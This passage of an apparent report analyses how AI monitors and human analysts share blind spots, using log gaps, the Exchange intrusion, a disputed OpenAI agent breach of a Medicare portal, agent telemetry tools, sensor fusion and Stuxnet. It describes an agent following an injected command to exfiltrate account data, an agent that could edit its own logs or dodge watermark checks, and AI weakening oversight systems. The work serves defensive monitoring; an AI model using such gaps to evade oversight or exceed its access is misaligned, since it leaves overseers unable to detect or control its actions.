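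An attacker can only use a gap that serves its goal. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 methods would yield the customer database. If the 20 methods that both overseers miss are spread at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one would yield the database. If the overseers share only two or three misses, the chance drops to between 19% and 27%. Reducing the overlap can therefore protect the company even from a fully informed attacker, provided that none of the methods both overseers still miss would yield the database. An AI agent may also come to use a gap without intending to, because its training rewarded whatever went unflagged.

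The company can make its gaps harder for an attacker to rely on by varying what it inspects. Suppose neither overseer can detect the copying of the customer database, which would cost the company $900,000, or of the mail archive, which would cost $300,000. Each night an investigator with separate evidence can examine one of the two and will catch any theft there. The attacker strikes once, and knows how often the investigator examines each but not which one the investigator will examine that night.

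If the investigator always examines the database, the attacker copies the mail archive and the company loses $300,000. Choosing by coin toss is worse, because the attacker goes for the database and succeeds half the time, for an expected loss of $450,000. If the investigator examines the database with probability p, the expected loss is $900,000 × (1 − p) from an attack on the database and $300,000 × p from an attack on the archive. The two are equal when p is 3/4, and the expected loss is then $225,000 whichever target the attacker chooses. Any other p would make one target more rewarding and raise the expected loss. The best random schedule therefore reduces the expected loss by a quarter compared with the best fixed rule.

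Random inspection works better against repeated acts than single ones. If the company examines one night in ten, a single theft goes undetected 90% of the time, but an agent that redirects the backups every night for 30 nights has a 4% chance of escaping detection. These figures depend on the investigator having evidence that the other overseers lack. The schedule must also stay secret, which may be difficult if the agent under inspection maintains the server that stores it.

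## When the event never reaches the record: logs and reports in security operations

If a theft and legitimate overnight work leave the same record, no overseer, however capable, can tell them apart from that record alone. An investigator with separate evidence can catch what the monitor and the analyst miss.

### The limit on any reader

Suppose the agent sometimes redirects the backups to a thief and sometimes, on an administrator's instructions, to a legitimate off-site store. The configuration log doesn't show where the backups go, so both redirections produce the same entry. An overseer who reads only that entry has to treat the two cases alike, and will either miss the theft or raise a false alarm about the off-site copy.

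Usually the overlap is only partial, since some thefts leave traces that harmless sessions never do. Statisticians measure how far two sets of records differ by their total variation distance, TV. If P(r) is the probability that a harmful session leaves record r, and Q(r) is the probability that a harmless session leaves it, then

TV = ½ × the sum of |P(r) − Q(r)| over all possible records r

TV is 0 if harmful and harmless sessions leave each record equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. It is the largest possible gap between the share of harmful sessions that an overseer flags and the share of harmless sessions it flags. An overseer achieves that gap by flagging exactly the records that a harmful session is more likely to leave than a harmless one.

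Now suppose that half of all sessions are harmful. An overseer who flags a share c of the harmful sessions and a share f of the harmless ones is wrong about ½(1 − c) + ½f of them all, which equals ½(1 − (c − f)). Since c − f can't exceed TV,

lowest possible error = ½(1 − TV)

The same bound applies to a panel of any size, because a majority vote, an analyst's note and an AI-written summary all derive from the record and cannot restore what it lacks. "The record" here means everything that reaches the overseers. It would include reports of slow backups, such as the one the database administrator never made, and these would make thefts a little easier to distinguish from ordinary nights.

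### Two good readers of an incomplete log

Suppose 70% of attacks leave a log entry that no harmless session leaves, and the other 30% look exactly like ordinary work. TV is then 0.7, so if half of all sessions are attacks, any overseer relying on the log will misjudge at least 15% of sessions. An overseer reaches that minimum by flagging every session with a telltale entry and missing the other 30% of attacks. To catch those too, it would have to flag every session that looks ordinary. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, the company would have to investigate about 3,330 harmless sessions for each extra attack it caught.

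Let the analyst and the monitor each catch 95% of the attacks in the log, with unrelated misses. Each then misses 33.5% of all attacks, made up of the 30% that the log lacks and a twentieth of the rest. The share that both miss is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05² = 30.2%

If their misses were unrelated across all attacks, the figure would be 11.2%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.85, entirely because of the gaps in the log.

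The company could instead add a second channel that captures half of all attacks. If its gaps are unrelated to the log's, it captures half of the attacks the log misses, leaving 15% of all attacks in neither. The table assumes that both overseers read both channels and that each catches 95% of the attacks that appear in at least one channel.

| What the company has | Attacks that every overseer misses |
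|---|---|
| One overseer, one log | 33.5% |
| Two overseers, one log | 30.2% |
| Two overseers who never misread the log | 30.0% |
| Two overseers and a second channel, gaps correlated at 0.3 | 22.1% |
| Two overseers and a second channel, gaps unrelated | 15.2% |

The company should judge a new channel by the share of attacks missing from the log that it would capture. The channel's overall capture rate is a poor guide to its value, because a channel that captures half of all attacks might capture every attack that the log lacks, or none of them.

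Error correlation is a poor target too. If the two overseers each caught only 80% of the attacks in the log, their correlation would fall to 0.55, but they would jointly miss slightly more of all attacks (32.8%). If they never misread the log, their correlation would rise to 1, even though they would jointly miss as few attacks as the log allows.

### The Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US Departments of State and Commerce. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge the tokens that Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, uses to recognise logged-in users. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, explains why one victim noticed the intrusion.

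The State Department had paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its security operations centre had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual access in that log. On 16 June the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been mistaken for normal use, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and called Microsoft. Few, if any, of the other victims had paid for the log.

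Commerce learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft then switched on the premium logging, but it had no earlier entries to supply because it had not collected them for a customer without the licence. Microsoft initially dated the theft to 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. The British victims had no enhanced logging either, so the NCSC could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

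The American cybersecurity agency CISA reproduced the theft with its own tokens and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries. An extra analyst at Commerce in early June would still have lacked those entries. The comparison between State and Commerce doesn't isolate the effect of having the log, because State also had three years' experience writing such rules, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations examined this large log in detail. The Board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum set of logs at no extra charge.

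Microsoft later found a far better record to search. After Microsoft revoked the stolen key, no legitimate system was signing with it, so any new signature made with that key had to come from the hackers. In terms of the bound, the total variation distance was close to 1. This helped Microsoft work out which accounts the hackers had reached, and most victims could not have found out otherwise.

How the hackers got the key remained unknown. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a corrupt insider and a quantum computer that could break its encryption. In September 2023 it said the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. But it had no log showing this and had found no crash dump containing the key, and it corrected the statement the following March. With so little evidence to separate the hypotheses, even a larger team of investigators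 could have settled on the wrong one.

### Intrusions that someone else notices first

Organisations often learn of a breach from outside. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. The organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. The attackers told it in 14% of cases, and other outside parties did in 34%. In ransomware cases, the attackers announced themselves 44% of the time.

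These figures don't show how often the evidence was missing, since some organisations surely had the relevant log entries and never examined them. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the true share that organisations detect themselves could be much lower than 52%.

Mandiant describes gaps in endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that many organisations rely on to watch for malicious behaviour on each computer. EDR often can't run on the appliances at the edge of a network, or on hypervisors, the systems that host many virtual computers on one machine. Intruders who control a hypervisor can copy a virtual computer's disk, including the database of an organisation's user accounts, without logging in to that computer. If a company feeds only EDR data to its analyst and its monitor, neither will see the copying. Mandiant recommends analysing network traffic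 and collecting logs from hypervisors.

Records can also disappear before anyone needs them. Intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for 393 days on average, but organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days. An investigator who arrives on day 393 will then find no logs showing how the intruders got in. Some intruders also wipe logs and disguise changes to files. Without these records, the victim may have to assume that the intruders took everything, and tell its customers so.

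To counter log wiping, Mandiant advises organisations to send log entries to central storage immediately and to raise an alarm when a log stops unexpectedly. The alarm is useful if harmless sessions rarely stop a log, because a stopped log is then evidence of an intruder.

### A report that took 84 days

People can report events missing from the logs, but their reports may come late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

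The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, after another 29 days, the company reported it to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's security staff found the email during a daily sweep the next afternoon, about 35 hours after it arrived. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

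An AI monitor at Services Australia that learned of breaches through such reports could not have flagged this one for 12 weeks, however capable it was. The portal's logs might have shown the agent's requests much sooner. The agency could have shortened the last stage by checking its inbox more often, but by at most a day and a half of the 84 days.

What the agent did is in dispute. Australia's prime minister said that it had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived code from the portal directed the statistics service to an entry point that required no login. The agent may simply have gone where the site sent it. OpenAI's email suggests it did more, describing a model that made the server carry out instructions and created a small test file there. Neither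 side had released the agent's activity logs by late September, so outsiders had very little evidence for deciding between the two accounts.

The same email says that OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to patients' records. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the review's logs were to show such access. If they would have shown it 70% of the time, finding nothing should multiply the odds that it happened by 0.3, compared with 0.01 if they would have shown it 99% of the time.

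### An agent's transcript and its computer's telemetry

A company that monitors an AI agent often starts with the transcript, which contains the agent's messages, written reasoning and requests to use tools. If the agent also writes a summary of its work, the summary is an even weaker source, because the agent chooses what to include. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids relying on the agent's choice by recording events automatically in the framework, the software that runs the agent and passes its requests to tools.

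Even a faithful framework log can be incomplete. If an agent runs a script with a single command, the log would show the command but not every file the script opened. The operating system can record those files, but its records don't show what the agent was trying to do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool that relies on these records can't distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a hijacked agent writing malware.

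AgentSight collects both kinds of evidence from outside the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. One program reads the traffic between the agent and its language model just before encryption or just after decryption. Another records when the agent, or anything it has started, launches a program, opens a file or makes a network connection. AgentSight links the two streams by tracing each program back to the agent that started it, finding actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and matching file names, addresses and commands in the response to those in the action. A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious behavior.

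In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions directed the agent to a web page containing a hidden command, and the agent followed it, reading a file of user accounts and sending it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them to 37, and the second model gave the session a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the stated task. The test shows that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues report only case studies, with no detection rate or false-alarm rate over a larger set of attacks.

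AgentSight slowed the agent only slightly. Across three programming tasks, each run three times with and without it, running time increased by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. These figures exclude the cost of the second model's analysis, which could matter more to a company with thousands of sessions a day.

AgentSight would probably have recorded only part of the theft in the running case. It would have shown the command that changed the backup policy, perhaps with the new destination, which the configuration log lacks. But it would have missed the nightly copying, because the backup service does that and AgentSight keeps only events from the agent and the programs the agent starts. The company would still need the storage log to see how much data left.

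### Reading the same record better

Another way to improve monitoring is to make the existing record easier to search. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find decisions a user would want to check, along with the evidence of those decisions. One part uses 100 real programming sessions, each cut off before the user objected to something the agent had done. In another part, the researchers changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 software projects so that the existing tests still passed, for example by replacing exact matching with a looser comparison.

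Their method groups pieces of evidence into behaviours, links related behaviours in a graph, and keeps a pointer from each piece to its source. The monitor reads the resulting views instead of the raw record. Sun and colleagues tried this with eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3.

On the real sessions, monitors that read the raw record cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. With the graph, every model improved by 3 to 12 percentage points, which raised the range to 37% to 61%. All eight models also got better at locating the altered code. But finding the evidence didn't guarantee that a model understood it, and one became slightly worse at identifying the decision that the user cared about.

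For three of the models, the average share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% among the shortest third of sessions to 42% among the longest third. The graph added about 11 points in the longest sessions. A company that adds logs without helping its overseers search them could therefore lose some of the benefit.

The method uses only information already available to the monitor, so it can't fill a gap in the record. In one demonstration, a coding agent's connection checks passed because they reused a saved response. The monitor found only that old response in the records and correctly warned that nobody had verified the live connection. Someone had to make a live request to learn whether the connection worked.

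Still, the AgentMonBench results make the 95% in the worked example seem too high, although the benchmark mostly concerns questionable decisions in programming and its scores aren't detection rates for attacks. Suppose each overseer caught only 60% of the attacks in the log. Then 41.2% of all attacks would get past both overseers. Teaching them to read the log perfectly would cut this to 30%, and adding the second channel with unrelated gaps instead would cut it to 28.6%, so the two remedies would help about equally. A company can find out whether its own misses come from gaps in the records or from the overseers' reading by checking whether any channel recorded the staged attacks that both overseers missed.

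### What a second channel shares with the first

The 15% figure assumes that the two channels have unrelated gaps, but two logs with different names can easily share an administrator. Suppose that in one attack in ten the intruder controls an account that can erase both, and that the 15% figure holds for the other nine. Then 23.5% of attacks leave no record, and adding channels that the same account can erase will never bring the figure below 10%.

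If the agent in the running case has full administrative rights on the servers, it could edit their logs and also switch off telemetry from their operating systems. Zheng and colleagues call the points where they collect data tamper-proof, which is reasonable for an agent with ordinary permissions but not for this one. The company would do better with a record the agent can't administer, such as a storage log in a separate account or traffic data from its network provider. The agent can't administer outsiders' records either, which is one reason outsiders' warnings are valuable even when they come late.

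Clocks are a less obvious link between logs. AgentSight can match events within half a second because both streams come from the same machine. If the company adds a storage log from another machine whose clock is two seconds off, matching that log within half a second will fail. Setting every machine's clock from one server solves this, but that server can then make all the logs wrong. An intruder who changed its time could make a theft appear to fall within scheduled maintenance in every log.

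Central storage has a similar tradeoff. Mandiant recommends it, and it protects log entries from an intruder who wipes the machine where they originated, but it also puts every channel in one place. Wang and colleagues' auditing engine sends all its traces to a central server, and the evaluation software reads from that server and writes its scores back to it. This design is convenient for comparing agents, its intended purpose. A company using it for security should keep a second copy that neither the agent nor the central server's administrators can alter.

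The channels may also share their software. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) mentions the July 2024 incident in which a faulty update from CrowdStrike, which makes EDR software, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A company that had this software on every machine could have lost that channel on all of them at once.

Channels with different vendors and administrators could still share a blind spot if AI writes their logging code. If the company asks one AI model to write the code for both its configuration log and its storage log, and the model wrongly treats backup traffic as noise, both logs will omit it. A monitor based on the same model might fail to flag the omission. Barrett and colleagues argue that AI systems are more prone than human employees to fail in the same way at the same time. They also warn that a model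 in use today could weaken the safety systems needed to oversee its successors, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much. They present this as a possible route to harm, not an observed one.

The company can test for many of these links by staging the same theft several times. It might give the attacker the administrator's account in one run, set the clock wrong in another and take the central store offline in a third, then check which channels still have a usable record. People who have not seen the logging code should choose the events staged to test it, since a model that left an event out of the code might also leave it out of the tests.

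## When several instruments are wrong together: lessons from sensor fusion

Engineers have combined instruments for much longer than companies have paired analysts with AI monitors, so they have better mathematics for shared errors and a longer record of accidents. They also have the advantage that they can often check a reading against the physical laws that govern an aircraft or a power station.

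### What averaging cannot remove

The formula behind the effective number of votes applies to instruments too. Suppose ten thermometers hang in the company's server room, and each one's error has variance σ². If any two errors have correlation r, a share r of that variance comes from something common to all of them, such as a nearby air vent, and averaging k thermometers reduces only the rest:

variance of the average = σ²(r + (1 − r)/k)

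If r is 0.3, averaging ten thermometers leaves 0.37 of the original variance, compared with 0.1 if their errors were independent.

The average is still better than a single reading, but the company may trust it too much. Suppose each thermometer has a standard deviation of 1°C. If the company assumes independence, it will expect the average to be within 0.62°C of the truth 95% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, the average will be off by more than that about 31% of the time.

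Estimating r from everyday readings can also give the wrong value. Ten thermometers might err independently all year and then all stick at 20°C because of one electrical fault. A company that had estimated r from the months before the fault would have had no warning.

### Combining estimates when nobody knows the correlation

Suppose two computers track a delivery robot and share their estimates. The first sends an estimate with variance 4 to the second, which sends it back unchanged. If the first computer treats the returned estimate as new evidence, it will combine the two and reduce the variance to 2. Another round trip reduces it to 1, although neither computer has taken a new measurement.

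Julier and Uhlmann (1997) introduced covariance intersection to prevent this sort of false confidence. Call the two estimates a and b, and let the matrices A and B describe their uncertainty in every direction. If the errors were independent, the engineer would add the inverse matrices, A⁻¹ + B⁻¹, to get the inverse of the combined uncertainty. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead, with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

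C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = C(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

Here c is the combined estimate and C is its stated uncertainty. The engineer chooses ω to make C as small as possible, for instance by minimising the total variance. If A and B don't understate the uncertainty, C won't either, whatever the correlation. In the example of the two computers, the variance stays at 4 however often they exchange the estimate.

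Covariance intersection reports less precision than a method that assumes independent errors. Suppose a camera locates the robot with a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, while a radar has the opposite strengths. Treating their errors as independent gives a variance of 0.8 in each direction, while covariance intersection, with ω at ½, gives 1.6. Both methods put the robot in the same place here and differ only in how much error they allow for. If the errors are independent, covariance intersection gives twice the true variance. But if they are correlated, the true variance can be as high as 1.44 in each of those two directions and 1.6 along a diagonal, so 0.8 would be far too low.

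When the estimate is a single number, such as a suspicion score, the best ω is 0 or 1, so the method keeps the more precise estimate and discards the other. The same limit applied to the company's two overseers, who together could miss as many sessions as the better one missed alone. Without knowing the correlation, the company can't count on any gain from the weaker overseer.

Covariance intersection also depends on realistic figures for each instrument's own uncertainty. An instrument that has stuck at one value may look very precise.

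### Two frozen sensors and a working one

An Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers use the readings to keep the angle within a safe limit. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the Mediterranean while its crew was demonstrating these protections, killing all seven people on board.

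In *Hands across the sea*, the French accident investigators David and Sartorius (2011) describe how the protections failed. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze in flight. According to the official findings, which Albright reproduces, the sensors' vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, normal angles for cruising, and the aircraft's systems didn't warn the crew.

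Airbus's manual specified an altitude of 14,000 feet for the demonstration, but the crew slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet and waited for the protections to act. The computers were still receiving the angle of attack from cruise, so they did not intervene. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays came from the same frozen sensors and were too low. Both the crew and the computers were relying on two sensors that agreed with each other but were wrong.

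The third sensor was working and set off a stall warning. The captain added thrust and tried to lower the nose, but the automatic trim had by then moved the tail's stabiliser fully nose-up, and nobody moved it back by hand. So the frozen sensors weren't the only cause. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Airbus's manual told crews to anticipate that the system under test might not work and to decide beforehand how they would stop the test.

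The aircraft did have a check on the vanes. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it by subtracting the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The results disagreed, which triggered a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice the message. This comparison could expose the two frozen vanes because a wing at a given speed and angle can only hold up a certain weight.

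A later incident shows how a vote can eliminate the only good reading. BFU (2015), an interim report by Germany's air accident investigators, concerns an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao in November 2014 with 109 people on board. The aircraft's computers compared the angle readings from three vanes with their average and rejected any that differed from it too much. Suppose two vanes are stuck at 4.5 degrees while the true angle is 1.5. The average is 3.5, so the working vane is off by 2 degrees and each stuck vane by only 1. Whatever the true angle, the working vane will be twice as far from the average as the stuck ones.

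Two of the A321's three vanes froze during the climb, and the computers rejected the third, which was working. The protections then pushed the nose down, and at one point the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The crew levelled off by holding the control stick well back, and asked technicians on the ground for help. A fault message had named the working vane, and the technicians suggested looking up the raw angles and, if necessary, switching off that vane's data unit. The crew switched it off, but this made no difference. After reviewing the raw angles, the technicians suspected that the other two vanes were frozen. The crew switched off the unit for one of those, and the aircraft flew normally again, 55 minutes after the descent began.

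The European regulator, EASA, later required airlines to replace certain vulnerable makes of sensor at both pilots' positions, but allowed one of those makes to stay in the standby position (*Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3*, 2018). Aircraft with two makes should be less likely to lose all three sensors at once, though EASA's stated reason for the change was that the older sensors coped worse with bad conditions. The two pilots' sensors still match, so a weakness in the new make could again produce two wrong readings against one right one.

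Instruments that share a fault don't always agree. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated a flight in which water collected in the aircraft's airspeed probes because their drain holes were blocked. All three airspeed systems gave wrong readings at various times during take-off and climb. The crew didn't notice, but the aircraft's systems detected the errors and issued alerts, including one for disagreement between the air data units. Voting or comparing readings is most likely to fail when a common cause pushes the instruments to the same wrong value.

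### A light that showed a command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes. An indicator light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had shut. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, and that the plant had added the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

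The operators and the indicator both relied on the command, but other instruments responded to the escaping water. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the reactor building, a sump that was filling up and falling coolant pressure. The emergency pumps had started automatically as the pressure dropped. The operators cut them back, and the accident would probably have stayed minor if they had left the pumps running. In this respect the automatic response was based on better evidence than the operators' decision, but the operators could override it.

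The company could make the same mistake with its logs. If the agent's framework writes "backup sent to internal store" as soon as the agent issues the command, the analyst and the monitor learn only what the agent requested, not where the data went. A confirmation that the storage service writes after receiving the data would be better evidence.

### Twenty-one seconds of normal readings

The misleading indicator at Three Mile Island was a design mistake, whereas Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, produced misleading readings on purpose. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) uses the malware's code and information about the plant to reconstruct how it worked.

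An early version attacked the system that protected the plant's centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and the pressure rose. The false readings went to the operators' screens, any software alarms, and the plant's own control program, which kept running but no longer controlled anything. People and automation both relied on readings that passed through one infected controller, so connecting more pressure sensors to it would not have helped. Langner thinks the malware also altered the calibration of separate pressure controllers so that they would treat any pressure as normal, but he is less sure of this.

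According to Langner, the later version, which changed the centrifuges' speed, used a simpler method than replaying old readings, though many accounts say it also replayed them. It suspended the normal control program, so nothing updated the values in the controller's memory, and any display that read them would have shown the speed from before the attack. An unchanging number would not have looked odd to operators, because rotor speed is normally constant. The malware raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and in another run slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop. Langner points out that staff could have heard such changes if they had taken off their ear protection.

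All this comes from the code, which shows what the attackers intended. How much damage Stuxnet did is still unclear, partly because outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected.

### How many false readings an estimate can survive

Control engineers have worked out when a system's state can be recovered even though an attacker has corrupted some of its sensors. The state is the set of quantities that describe the system at a given moment, such as a train's position and speed. The system is observable if its sensors' readings over time are enough to determine the state.

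*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, a 2013 paper, shows that s corrupted sensors are tolerable only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2s sensors. The number doubles because two different states might both explain the readings, one if a certain s sensors are corrupted and the other if a different s are. The remaining sensors' readings would then have to fit both states, which is impossible if those sensors are enough to determine the state. If they aren't, an attacker can choose false readings that make a wrong state fit as well as the true one.

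When every sensor measures the same quantity, the condition is that most of them must read correctly. Three sensors can tolerate one false reading, and five can tolerate two. On Flight 888T, two of the three sensors failed. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) states the general limit: nobody can be sure of reconstructing the state once an attacker controls half or more of the sensors.

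A majority of correct sensors isn't always enough, though. Suppose a train has two position sensors and ten speedometers. If an attacker shifts one sensor's position readings by a constant 100 metres, they will still change at the right rate, so the speedometers can't show which position is wrong. Corrupting one sensor out of twelve is therefore enough to leave the train's position in doubt. Similarly, if two storage logs give different locations for a backup, ten logs of configuration changes may not show which is right.

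Checking the condition by brute force is also laborious. With 30 sensors, of which an attacker might corrupt five, an engineer would have to consider about 30 million ways of removing ten. The company also has to choose s, and should base it on how many channels a single fault or intruder could reach. That number can be higher than the 1 suggested by a record of sensors failing one at a time, because a careless rinse can disable two sensors and an infected controller can falsify them all.

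### Testing the readings with a secret signal

Mo and Sinopoli (2009) proposed a way to detect replayed readings, later called physical watermarking. The controller adds small, secret random changes to its commands, for example by turning a heater very slightly up and down. Live temperature readings will follow the pattern of these changes, while a recording made earlier will contain the response to an older pattern.

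The changes have to be small, so the test takes time. Suppose they move each reading by a tenth as much as ordinary noise does. The controller can multiply each reading's deviation by the expected response and add up the results over N readings. On average, the totals for live and replayed readings will differ by about 0.1 × √N standard deviations, which reaches 3 after 900 readings. An alarm threshold halfway between the two would then miss about 7% of replays and raise a false alarm in about 7% of normal periods. At one reading a second, 900 readings take 15 minutes, as long as Stuxnet's overspeed run. Doubling the size of the changes cuts the time to under four minutes but quadruples the variance they add to the plant's behaviour.

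In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) look for the best compromise between detection and control when the operator doesn't know exactly how the plant responds. Their algorithm learns the plant's response while it runs, and they prove that the watermark converges to the best one. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) builds the watermark from randomly delayed feedback and evaluates watermarks in general by the same two measures: how often they expose a replay and how much they worsen control.

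The method fails if the attacker can see the secret pattern and knows how the plant responds, because the attacker can then include the expected response in the false readings. Stuxnet ran inside the controller, where it could probably have seen the pattern. The pattern must also affect the sensor being tested, so small changes to a heater can test a thermometer but not a door sensor. The idea might have worked on flight 888T, since a slight change in pitch would have moved a working vane but not a frozen one.

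For the company, the nearest equivalent is the harmless marker that David S suggested injecting into logs. The company could start small backups of dummy data at random times and check that each one appears in the storage log. This would expose a log that had stopped or that an intruder had replaced with last week's entries. But an agent that controls the server could let the dummy entries through and delete only those about the theft, so passing the test would show that the log is live but not that it is complete.

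### People as sensors

Engineers have also applied estimation theory to human reports, such as social media posts after a disaster. They try to work out which claims are true and which people are reliable at the same time, a task called truth discovery. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) explains that some methods assume sources don't copy each other, and therefore that false reports will usually differ while true ones agree. *The Age of Social Sensing* (2018) points out that people spread rumours, unlike working physical sensors.

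Suppose an employee is three times as likely to report a failed backup when the backup has failed as when it hasn't, and 10% of backups fail. Five independent reports raise the probability of a failure to 96%. If four of the five employees are only repeating the first, the probability should be 25%.

In 2012, Dong Wang, Tarek Abdelzaher, Lance Kaplan and colleagues developed a widely cited algorithm for estimating both how reliable sources are and how likely their claims are to be true. It starts with a guess about each source's reliability and uses it to calculate the probability of each claim. It then re-estimates each source's reliability from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If the algorithm ignores copying between sources, a popular rumour looks well supported, so everyone who repeated it looks more reliable and their other claims get extra weight.

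In *Using Humans as Sensors* (2014), Wang and the same collaborators accounted for who follows whom on a social network. Their model treats a claim differently if someone the source follows has already made it, so that a repeat doesn't count as a new observation. They also worked on physical constraints, according to the bibliography of *A Survey on Social-Physical Sensing* (2021). A simple example of such a constraint is that nobody can witness events in two distant cities at once.

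These models need data on who could have copied whom, but a conversation over lunch leaves no record. *Using Social Network Information in Bayesian Truth Discovery* (2018) uses communities within the social network to better estimate the kinds of mistakes each person makes. This could help with colleagues who often talk to each other, though the company would still have to guess many of the links.

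In the running case, staff might file five support tickets blaming the network for a slow backup. If all five trace back to one remark by the database administrator, a monitor that counts them as independent observations will be far too confident. The company could reduce this risk by asking people to record whether they saw a problem themselves or heard about it, and from whom.

### What office logs lack

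In each of the three cases, physical laws tied the hidden fact to something people could have measured or heard: the aircraft's weight, the temperature of a drain pipe, the pitch of the centrifuges. Office logs have far fewer such ties. No law of nature connects a change of backup policy to the person who authorised it, and a log entry can be missing without making any other entry impossible. Secure estimation and watermarking also require a model of how the system should behave. Engineers can write one for a heater or a train, but nobody can predict an AI agent's next command nearly as well.

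Some physical limits apply to computers. Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes at least 4.4 hours. In the running case, the copying doubled the length of the backup, which the database administrator noticed. If the configuration log implies one copy but the network provider's meter shows twice the expected traffic, the company knows that something is missing from its records, even if the agent has edited every log on the company's servers.

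However, the meter can't distinguish a theft from a legitimate off-site backup any better than the configuration log can. To tell them apart, the company has to find out whether anyone authorised the second copy, which again depends on what people chose to write down.

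## When attention is limited and people follow the machine

Even a complete record is only useful if somebody examines the right part of it. The analyst in the running case saw the alert about the backup policy, but it was one of sixty. Some large security operations centres receive thousands of alerts a day and use AI to decide which ones a person sees first, or at all. The analyst then misses some things because of how the AI ranked them, and an AI that also learns from the analyst's decisions gets some of its own blind spots from them.

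### More alerts than anyone can read

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large centre where only about one alert in 10,000 involved a real attack. At that rate, a filter that passes on 99% of real attacks and only 1% of harmless alerts still sends the analyst about 100 harmless alerts for every real one. Stefan Axelsson described this problem more than two decades ago, and it remains a main cause of alert fatigue.

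Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue as the point when any of three measures exceeds what the centre can tolerate: how many harmless alerts analysts mistake for attacks, how many alerts get no decision, and how far analysts' accuracy drops during a shift. Analysts cope by muting whole categories of alert, skimming by severity or trusting the tool's severity score. An attacker can exploit these habits. Muting all alerts from maintenance windows, for example, would hide the redirected backups from both the analyst and a monitor reading the same queue.

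People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The order of the queue matters too. *CT0* (2026) tested how well an AI model could prioritise about 1.6 million alerts, combined into 47,064 groups, for a team with time to review a quarter of the groups. The model selected only 6.0% of the groups that contained attacks. A simple ordering based on alert counts kept 42.4%, and random selection would have kept about 25%. The model was given little besides alert signatures and rough counts, so one with more information might do much better. But an analyst working through this queue would never have seen 94% of the attack groups, and so would have missed the same attacks as the model without having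 assessed them.

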